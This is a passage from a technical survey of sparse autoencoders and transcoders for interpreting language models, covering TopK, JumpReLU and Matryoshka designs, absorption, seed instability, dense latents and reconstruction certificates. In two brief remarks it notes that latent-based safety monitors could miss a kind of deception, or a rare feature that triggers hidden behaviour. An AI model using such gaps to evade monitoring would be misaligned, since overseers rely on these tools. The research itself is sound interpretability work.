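TopK autoencoders, which OpenAI researchers applied to language models in 2024, use the same rule as the k-winner layers described earlier. They keep the k highest scores for each token, even if representing that token takes more or fewer than k latents. In the table, TopK drops a fairly strong latent on the first token and keeps a very weak one on the second.

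The choice of k can matter a lot. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them with k = 20 but only 23.4 percent with k = 50. With a real language model, nobody knows the right value of k in advance.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k highest scores in the whole batch. This makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, so after training the method switches to a fixed threshold, which is the average, across batches, of the lowest score kept. One autoencoder trained this way activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the start-of-text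 marker, which carries little information.

JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed them for cases where a latent has a high score when its feature is present and a low but positive score when the feature is absent. A ReLU can remove these false signals only if training lowers all the scores, including the correct ones. Gated autoencoders, an earlier solution, use one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine how strongly.

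JumpReLU autoencoders use an L0 penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the loss for the activation 0.8A is now 0.2 if the latent keeps its full value and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is off, so the latent stays on at 0.8. For 0.4A, the loss with the latent off is only 0.4² = 0.16, so the latent goes to zero. In this simple case, the best threshold is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45.

Training has to find these thresholds despite the missing gradient. If a threshold moves from 0.30 to 0.31, nothing changes for a token unless its score lies between those values. But the loss averaged over many tokens changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that change from the tokens whose scores fall within a very narrow window around the threshold. If turning the latent off for those tokens would reduce the penalty more than it would increase the error, training raises the threshold.

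The penalty weight only indirectly determines how many latents are active, so researchers may have to train several autoencoders to get the number they want. *Gemma Scope 2* handles this by penalising the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one of these methods. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK's on a model with 9 billion parameters. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK's reconstructions were more accurate than JumpReLU's on two smaller models, but that JumpReLU usually did less damage to the predictions of the larger of the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that few comparisons have rigorously accounted for how much autoencoders of the same type differ when only the random starting point changes.

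### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders address a different problem, in which the latent for a general concept stays off when a more specific latent is active. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. Suppose a model represents a comma as P + M, where P and M are perpendicular unit vectors that stand for punctuation in general and commas in particular. An autoencoder can use one latent for each, with an L1 penalty of 2, or a single latent that points along P + M, with a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second is sparser, so training favors it. The general punctuation latent then stays off for commas, and anyone using it to find punctuation will miss them.

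Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require the first part of the list to rebuild the activation without the rest. The loss adds up the errors for several cut-off points m:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. In their largest experiment, the cut-offs were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. A small extra term for dead latents completed the loss, and BatchTopK kept the latents sparse.

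In the comma example, suppose the punctuation latent is in the first group and the comma latent is in a later one. The first group leaves a squared error of 2 if the punctuation latent stays off, and turning it on reduces the error to 1. The comma latent then only has to add M, so the general punctuation latent stays reliable as the dictionary grows.

With an average of 40 active latents, the nested version explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. Some loss of accuracy is expected because nesting prevents a shortcut that makes reconstructions sparser. The nested version also took about 50 percent longer to train, but its general latents missed far fewer of the cases they should cover.

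*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in different training runs. Autoencoders trained with hierarchical losses also still had the trouble with concept hierarchies that *From Flat to Hierarchical* found in ordinary ones.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder on the output of a feedforward layer shows what the layer produced, but not how. Tracing one of the autoencoder's latents back through the layer is hard because the latent usually depends on very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response.

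A transcoder imitates the layer instead. It takes the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output y:

ŷ = b′ + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ, with z = ReLU(Wx + b)

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

A transcoder uses the same equations as the autoencoder, except that the target is y instead of x. Like the transcoder, a feedforward layer multiplies its input by weights, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by weights again, so the transcoder is a wider version of the layer with far fewer active units.

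This makes it easier to trace how latents influence each other. If latent i in one layer has the activation zᵢ and adds the direction dᵢ to the residual stream, its direct contribution to the score of latent j in a later layer is

zᵢ × (wⱼ · dᵢ)

where wⱼ is the row of encoder weights for latent j. The first factor depends on the input, while the second is the same for every text. If wⱼ · dᵢ is 0.5, latent i adds 1 to the score of latent j whenever its own activation is 2. The formula covers only the direct path between the layers. To include paths through attention, researchers hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at their values for one particular text.

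Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found the transcoders at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. But a transcoder only has to match the layer's output, and it could reach that output by different steps than the layer does.

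McDougall's team also trained transcoders with a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = b′ + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + Vx

Part of a feedforward layer's computation is roughly linear. The matrix V can handle that part, leaving the latents to represent the rest. Including V improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity.

Anthropic researchers introduced cross-layer transcoders to handle features that several layers build up or pass along. Each latent takes its input from one layer but can add to the feedforward output of that layer and every later layer. A feature then needs one latent instead of a copy in each layer, which makes diagrams of how latents affect each other smaller. However, the number of sets of dictionary directions grows quickly with depth. For a model with 20 layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 sets, compared with 20 for separate transcoders.

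Such a transcoder can match the original model's activations on a given text exactly if attention and normalisation are held fixed and correction terms are added for the remaining errors. This match is little evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the correction terms make up for its errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when an 18-layer model ran on the reconstructions alone, its most likely next token agreed with the original model's on only about half of the texts.

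A related method, the crosscoder, rebuilds the activations of several layers, or of two different models, from one shared set of latents. Researchers can use it to find features that persist across layers or exist in only one of the models.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces a direction for each latent but no label. The most common way to label a latent is to search a large amount of text for the passages that activate it most, then look for what they have in common. Since a dictionary can have a million latents, a language model usually writes the descriptions. Long passages contain a lot of irrelevant text, so some researchers shorten each one to a version that still produces at least half of the original activation. Shu and colleagues report that the resulting descriptions cover more of the relevant cases but also more irrelevant ones.

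McDougall's team tested such descriptions much as Yang and colleagues did, by having a language model use them to pick out the passages that activate a latent. Latents that activated less often tended to score slightly better.

A label can pass such a test and still be vague. Google DeepMind (2025) shows a latent labelled as related to online scams and fraudulent emails. It is active on "Nigerian Prince", but also on "defrauding" and "spot a scam". Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether the latent detects a scam or any discussion of scams, which would matter to anyone using it as a warning sign. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing each description on difficult counterexamples and checking that it doesn't fit other latents equally well.

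The methods above describe what activates a latent, which may differ from what the latent does. For example, a latent could be active on an opening quotation mark and make a closing mark more likely later. To estimate a latent's effect, researchers take the dot product of its dictionary direction with the output vector of each word in the vocabulary. The latent directly makes the words with the highest results more likely. Frequent words often have long output vectors, so they can appear on the lists of many unrelated latents. The calculation also leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

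Researchers can test how a latent affects a model's output by changing the latent. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answering an English prompt unexpectedly mixed in Chinese text. A latent associated with Chinese was highly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. This supports the label better than a list of similar passages would, although it is a single case that the team chose as an illustration.

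### From small models to open collections

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers tried to label the neurons of language models directly. OpenAI, for instance, used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. But many neurons had no single meaning to describe. Shu and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

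In 2023, two groups of researchers, one of them at Anthropic, showed that sparse autoencoders could find more interpretable units in small language models. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, which were among the companies' most capable models at the time. The latents they found included one for excessive praise, which responded to phrases like "a generous and gracious man", and one for statements that people have flaws. These results showed that the method could produce recognisable latents in very large models, but researchers outside the companies couldn't study the models' activations themselves.

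Researchers then began releasing open collections of sparse autoencoders for downloadable models, starting in 2024 with Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1. The table compares two of the largest collections released since then.

| | *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) | *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Gemma 3 models, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
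| Autoencoders in each layer | Attention output, feedforward output, residual stream | Residual stream |
| Latents per autoencoder | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Active latents per token | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Method | JumpReLU with nested dictionaries | TopK |
| Transcoders | Yes | No |

Training sparse autoencoders can take a lot of storage and computation. *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, an article in Open Source For You, quotes Google DeepMind's figures for the project: about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters in total, many times the number in the largest model it covers. Only four layers of each model have autoencoders with a million latents, and only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders covering every layer.

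Newer autoencoders mostly change what a latent can represent or how many latents can be active. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe some that use groups of directions to represent concepts that need more than one dimension, and others that choose the number of active latents by estimating each input's complexity. One method sets targets for how often latents should be active. On artificial data, it recovered every feature when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9 percent of features when they didn't.

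Several recent designs use the order of the tokens, which ordinary autoencoders ignore because they process each token separately. The topic of a paragraph lasts for many tokens, while a feature of a single word may last for only one. Some of these autoencoders favour latents that change slowly, and others separate new information from information that could be predicted from the earlier text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that learns a different timescale for each feature.

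Sparse autoencoders may need other kinds of research more than better designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that more accurate reconstructions at the same sparsity don't reliably improve results in practical uses. McDougall and colleagues write that they have become less interested in new designs than in large-scale studies of circuits and in real tasks, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely.

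## What sparse reconstruction distorts or leaves out

A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards accurate reconstructions and few active latents. It doesn't measure whether the latents match features that the model uses, so training can favour latents that don't. Even a good set of latents leaves some reconstruction error.

### Composed latents

A composed latent merges two properties that can each occur without the other, such as red and triangle. Training can favour it for the same reason as in the previous section's comma example. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length one, a red-triangle latent has an L1 penalty of about 1.41, compared with 2 for separate latents.

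A larger dictionary makes composition easier because the autoencoder has more latents to assign to combinations of properties. With two colours and two shapes, four latents are enough either for the separate properties or for all their combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, the separate properties need 20 latents, while the combinations need 100.

It can be hard to say when a composed latent is a mistake. If red things are nearly always triangles, "red triangle" may be a better description than separate features for "red" and "triangle". The forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tried to demonstrate composition in a network with two hidden dimensions. A commenter objected that the L1 penalty had just found the directions that fit the data best. The poster agreed that the true features of the first data set weren't the intended ones, so the autoencoder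 hadn't composed anything.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites some evidence of composition in language models. A second sparse autoencoder, applied to the latents of the first, could often approximate one latent as a mixture of a few more basic ones.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent stays off in some cases where it should be active, as the punctuation latent did for commas, because a more specific latent carries both meanings. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and reproduced it with four artificial features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the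 latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. Feature 0 was present on 25 percent of inputs and feature 1 on 5 percent, so the latent for feature 0 missed a fifth of its cases.

Chanin and colleagues found a real example in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active as the first latent normally is, so it contributed a similar amount. When they set this second latent to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was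 therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the "starts with S" latent was off.

Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing their size or sparsity didn't solve it. Sparser autoencoders tended to have first-letter latents with few false alarms but many misses, and less sparse ones the reverse. None of the autoencoders matched a probe trained directly on the activations.

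Researchers usually label a latent by examining the texts that activate it most, so they don't see the texts where it should activate but doesn't. This is a serious problem for safety monitoring, because a latent for deception could have a convincing label and still fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent.

*HiPACE* (2026) derives a condition for a related trade-off. It uses "absorption" for the opposite replacement, in which one general latent stands in for several specific ones. Suppose k specific concepts from one family are present, and each adds a detail of length α, at right angles to the others. Using only the general latent leaves an error of kα² and costs λ for one active latent. Using k specific latents leaves no error but costs kλ. The general latent is cheaper when

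λ > α² k/(k − 1)

With three concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.4, one general latent gives a lower loss than three specific ones (1.15 versus 1.2). At λ = 0.3, the three specific latents give the lower loss (0.9 versus 1.05). The same concepts can therefore appear as one latent or three, depending on the λ that the researcher chose.

### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. Suppose the model represents a comma as P + 0.5M, where P stands for punctuation and M for what distinguishes commas from other punctuation. A shared punctuation latent that points along P leaves a squared error of 0.25. A latent for commas alone leaves no error and is still the only active latent. If the dictionary has room, splitting improves the reconstruction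 without making it less sparse.

Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lowercase l. They don't consider such a split a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to find and a user can combine them. But if every punctuation mark has its own latent, there may be none for punctuation in general, even if that is the category the model uses. Absorption is harder to deal with, because the general latent still exists and looks complete.

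*C²R* (2026) attributes feature splitting and absorption to the loss, which measures sparsity separately for each activation and so doesn't require a concept to activate the same latent in different contexts. Adding a penalty for such inconsistency substantially reduced both problems without making reconstructions less accurate.

### Different seeds, different latents

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If autoencoders found the model's true features, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and dictionary directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.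 (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42 percent of their latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent for the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had good explanations, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A missing latent for a concept may therefore reflect the seed rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

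Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared, counting a match when the dictionary directions were at least 0.7 similar. On average, latents reappeared about 75 percent of the time. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the matching criterion ignored the encoder, and the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes.

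The table compares several types of autoencoder on the same layer of GPT-2. Stable latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5 percent. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
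| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.3 | 9.7 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

The L1 autoencoders were the most stable but gave the least accurate reconstructions. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstructions and predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when four times as many were removed to offset their lower activity. Descriptions of the unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more often (39 percent, against 11 percent for stable ones).

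The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many features in two dimensions, different sets of directions can describe the plane about equally well. This could explain many unstable latents, though the experiment doesn't show it explains all.

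One remedy is to pool the latents from several runs, keep those that reappear most often and train briefly from that starting point. The resulting autoencoder was more stable and explained nearly as much variance. But stability doesn't guarantee correctness, because every run may produce the same composed latent if the loss favours it.

### What the 2025 theory proves

These failures may occur only because real models don't fit the method's assumptions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which the assumptions hold. In that case, every activation is a sum of true feature directions in non-negative amounts, and features are rare enough that considering them one at a time approximates the loss. The results cover sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders.

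They show that even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the true features. With more latents than features, many solutions have zero reconstruction error, and some of these recover none of the true features. The loss they analyse has no separate sparsity penalty, so sparsity comes only from the activation function. An L1 penalty would rule out some of these solutions, but it can favour other wrong ones, as in the red triangle example.

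Training can also settle on a solution with avoidable errors. Suppose the true features are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the autoencoder has two latents. Latent 1 has the value 1 for either feature and the dictionary direction (½, ½), while latent 2 never activates. The autoencoder then reconstructs both features as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ each. Changing only the dictionary can't reduce this error, and neither can changing only the encoder, as long as it still uses latent 1 for both features and leaves latent 2 off. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum, because one latent per feature would give no error. They prove that such a minimum exists for any assignment of features to latents that an encoder can produce and that gives at least one latent more than one feature.

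This example doesn't show how often training gets stuck, because training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. Here, both can change gradually until latent 1 represents only A, without the loss ever rising. But the total error stays at 1 until latent 2 becomes active again, which helps explain why restarting dead latents works. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting them led to a lower final loss.

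The theory also shows that absorption is possible. If one encoder can give all dog breeds a shared latent, another can give at least one breed, such as the Border Collie, its own latent while the others still share one. Chanin and colleagues' argument about the training loss explains why training would tend to produce absorption.

Tang and colleagues suggest fixing some latents to directions known in advance, which generally improved recovery of the remaining features in synthetic data. However, this requires known features or labelled examples, and one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders is that they need neither.

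### What hierarchical autoencoders repair

The Matryoshka autoencoders described in the previous section reduce absorption, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that a softer form remains. When a general and a specific latent are both active, the general one tends to weaken as the specific one strengthens. Someone who counts the general latent as active only above some threshold could therefore still miss cases where the general concept is present. The paper suggests that a less sparse autoencoder with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

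*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each specific latent has a parent and can be active only when the parent is. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. The method regularly moves dead latents to parents that seem to need more children.

Cao and colleagues show that a common test for hierarchies among latents is too weak. The test treats one latent as the parent of another if the first is nearly always active when the second is. In one case, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. The researchers therefore also require the parent's direction to help rebuild the specific concept. By this stricter standard, their autoencoder found far more valid pairs than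 the alternatives.

On GPT-2, it avoided absorption and splitting about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders did, and its reconstructions were more accurate. But it had many dead latents, and some of its pairs still failed the stricter test. The strict rule also means that if a parent is wrongly off, all of its children are off too.

Results for matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, are mixed. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that it captured artificial hierarchies better than other autoencoders did. In Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, matching pursuit had the most accurate reconstructions but did worse than ordinary TopK on absorption and splitting. Success on an artificial hierarchy may therefore not carry over to a language model.

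*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses consistency between training runs. After each run, the method selects the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions and copies their encoder directions into the next run, where they stay fixed. After seven runs with about 65,000 latents each, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two runs. Because their encoder directions were carried over, this overlap shows that the latents remained useful, but not that independent runs would find them again.

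### Latents that are active much of the time

Sparse autoencoders also produce dense latents, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define as latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, they argue that many of these latents represent something real, though some researchers have treated them as flaws and added penalties to remove them.

To test whether training creates dense latents by accident, researchers removed all the directions covered by these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the autoencoder learned dense latents again. So the dense latents come from a particular part of the model's activations.

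Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If such a quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two will be active on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latents:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
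- In the middle layers, some seem to track the current topic. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
- Some affect the entropy of the output, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They do this partly through the normalisation before the output.
- In the last layer, some make words with a particular first letter more or less likely.
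- In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from words like "the" and "in".

An experiment on the topic latents suggests that their meaning depends on the text. Strengthening one latent of a pair often moved the model's continuation toward whatever that latent had tracked earlier in the same text. A language model judged whether each continuation was more like one latent's examples or the other's. When the examples came from the same text, 2 to 5 percent of its judgements were "unclear", compared with 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. If so, a fixed label can't describe these latents, but they may instead represent some general property that nobody has recognised.

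These results suggest that a model's computation can't be described entirely in sparse terms. Position in a sentence matters for nearly every prediction, so it makes sense for a model to represent it all the time. A value that is always present can still be easy to understand, like the reading on a speedometer. But such quantities don't fit the assumption that every feature is rarely active, and a penalty on dense latents would hide them or spread them over other latents.

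A latent's strength of activation also matters, not just whether it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes a small model that copies pairs of tokens and represents their order by the relative strength of two features. Some of the autoencoders' latents took different values for different orders, so a list of active latents would omit the order.

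Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may cover the right part of the activation space but with the wrong directions, because features that nearly always occur together are hard to separate.

### The reconstruction error

The part of an activation that the latents don't reconstruct may still affect the model's output. Researchers can add this error back so that the model runs normally, as Chanin and colleagues did in their ablations, but part of the computation then passes through this unlabeled error. They can test how much the model depends on the error by leaving it out and comparing the outputs.

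In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) did this at eight layers of Llama 3 8B, one at a time. The loss in the table is the average number of bits needed to predict a token, after a smoothing step explained below. The last column shows accuracy on HellaSwag, where random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Layer replaced | Same most likely token (%) | Loss (bits) | HellaSwag (%) |
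|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 15.7 | 27.3 |
| 12 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 30.6 |
| 20 | 36.2 | 8.7 | 44.1 |
| 24 | 46.6 | 7.9 | 54.1 |
| 30 | 67.0 | 6.2 | 58.2 |

Replacing an early layer with its sparse reconstruction almost destroyed the model's performance. Even replacing layer 30 changed the model's most likely next token a third of the time. Reconstructions of early layers were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors. In the corresponding test on GPT-2 Small, the effect varied much less between layers.

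The figures for Llama probably understate how well its autoencoders can perform. Their designers trained them with 192 active latents per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 so that they could compare models at the same sparsity. The results are still a fair measure of how much a reader loses by looking at just 64 latents.

### A certificate for the reconstruction

A test on a sample of text may give a good result by chance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore used measurements of the model with its reconstruction in place to derive a bound on the original model's average loss over all text of the same kind. They reason that if this bound is informative, the reconstruction must have kept much of what the model uses to predict text.

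The guarantee requires the model and the autoencoder to stay fixed, and the test passages to be independent random samples of the text in question. The loss also needs an upper limit, because otherwise one confident mistake could make the average arbitrarily large. Mixing the model's predictions half and half with equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary provides that limit. The pool of latents is collected from separate text and includes every latent that is ever among the 64 strongest.

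With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the model's true average loss is then no more than

L + E + Δm + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

L is the measured loss when the reconstruction uses only latents from the pool. E is the average change in loss caused by the full reconstruction, and m is the share of test passages that need a latent from outside the pool. Δ is the range of possible losses, about 17 bits for Llama, and N is the number of test passages. The last two terms account for sampling error and shrink as N grows.

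For layer 30 of Llama, with 10,000 passages and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6.2 + 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 7.9 bits. Testing the model directly, without the autoencoder, gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits. The first bound is looser partly because it counts the damage from reconstruction twice, once in L and again in E. The certificate is therefore a poor way to bound the model's loss, and its only purpose is to test the reconstruction.

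Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if its bound is below the loss from assigning every token in the vocabulary equal probability, which is about 17 bits for Llama. With between 2,000 and about 5,000 passages, they obtained informative certificates for one autoencoder each on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama, even under a stricter version that allows for every possible pool of the same size. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama, the bound would stay above 17 bits with any amount of test data, but certificates for layers 20 and above could be informative.

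This is a very weak standard. At layer 20, the reconstruction changes the most likely token almost two-thirds of the time and raises the loss from 5.3 to 8.7 bits, but it can still earn a certificate. Failure to earn one is a useful warning, but a certificate is little evidence that the reconstruction follows the model closely. The measured change in loss and the share of matching tokens are more informative.

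The certificate also doesn't depend on what the latents mean. In another test, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the activation values but assigned them to the wrong latents, which made the reconstructions much worse. They point out that the same might happen with a dictionary that no person could interpret.

The guarantee's main weakness for safety is that it covers only the average change in loss. Suppose a reconstruction leaves out a feature that affects one token in 100,000. Even if the loss on that token changes by the full 17 bits, the average changes by only 0.00017 bits. Omitting a feature that matters only in rare cases, such as one that triggers hidden behaviour, would therefore barely affect the certificate.

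## Tests of whether sparse features are more interpretable

Researchers have developed several scores for how easy a neuron or latent is to understand, and the latents of sparse autoencoders do better than the model's own neurons on most of them. But autoencoders with random parts, and autoencoders trained on models that have learned nothing, sometimes score nearly as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders.

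### Scoring a latent by its label

The most common score comes from a test in which a language model labels a latent and a model then uses the label to predict which new passages activate it. If 10 of 20 passages activate the latent and the model classifies 17 of the 20 correctly, the score is 0.85, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. In a variant called fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

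A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the label was bad. A vague label can also score well, especially when the test uses random passages. Suppose a latent responds only to Texan rental contracts, and its label is "legal text". If the inactive passages are a random sample of the internet, hardly any of them are legal texts, so the label predicts almost perfectly which passages activate the latent.

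### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the label from the test by adapting the word intrusion task to passages. The evaluator sees five short passages with highlighted tokens and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four activate it about equally strongly. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time.

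The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time when the other passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, took the same test. Its scores for the latents correlated at 0.84 with the human scores, close to the 0.87 between two people on a smaller set. It tended to do slightly worse than the humans, so it probably wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. This is decent evidence that a model can stand in for a human rater on this task, but the sample was small and the raters had designed the test. They also didn't rate any neurons, so the study can't show that latents are easier to understand than neurons.

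In another version of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength. If latents were simply on or off and had one meaning each, finding that passage would be a guess, right 20 percent of the time. A language model found a very weak activation among very strong ones 51 percent of the time. So the strength of an activation often carries information about the text, and a label based only on the strongest examples will miss it.

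### Sparse units against dense ones

Early evidence for sparse autoencoders came from a version of the label test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that latents scored higher than directions from other methods, especially in early layers. All the scores were lower when the test used only random text, without adding the text that produced the strongest activations, but the latents still scored higher than the other directions.

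*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares models with and without sparse neurons, so its test doesn't depend on whether an autoencoder describes its model correctly. A language model labelled 100 random neurons from each model and used the labels to classify new passages.

| Model | Label score |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Dense, equally wide | 0.667 |
| Dense, narrower, with the same loss as the sparse model | 0.605 |
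| Dense, narrowest | 0.565 |

The most useful comparison is with the equally wide dense model, because it shows that most of the gain came from sparsity rather than from having more neurons. The sparse model had to be eight times as wide as a dense model to predict text equally well.

### How well units separate concepts

A unit can respond to several concepts and still tell them apart, for example by being weakly active for sports news and strongly active for business news. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, therefore compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept. For k concepts with distributions f₁ to fₖ, their separability score is

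D = √(JSD / log₂ k), with JSD = H(average of the fᵢ) − average of the H(fᵢ)

where H is the entropy in bits. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 75 percent of sports articles and 25 percent of business articles, and weakly active on the rest. The average distribution is half strong and half weak, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.81 bits. JSD is then 0.19 and D is 0.43.

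The table shows the average score over all units for Gemma 2 2B and for two autoencoders trained on it.

| Concepts | Neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

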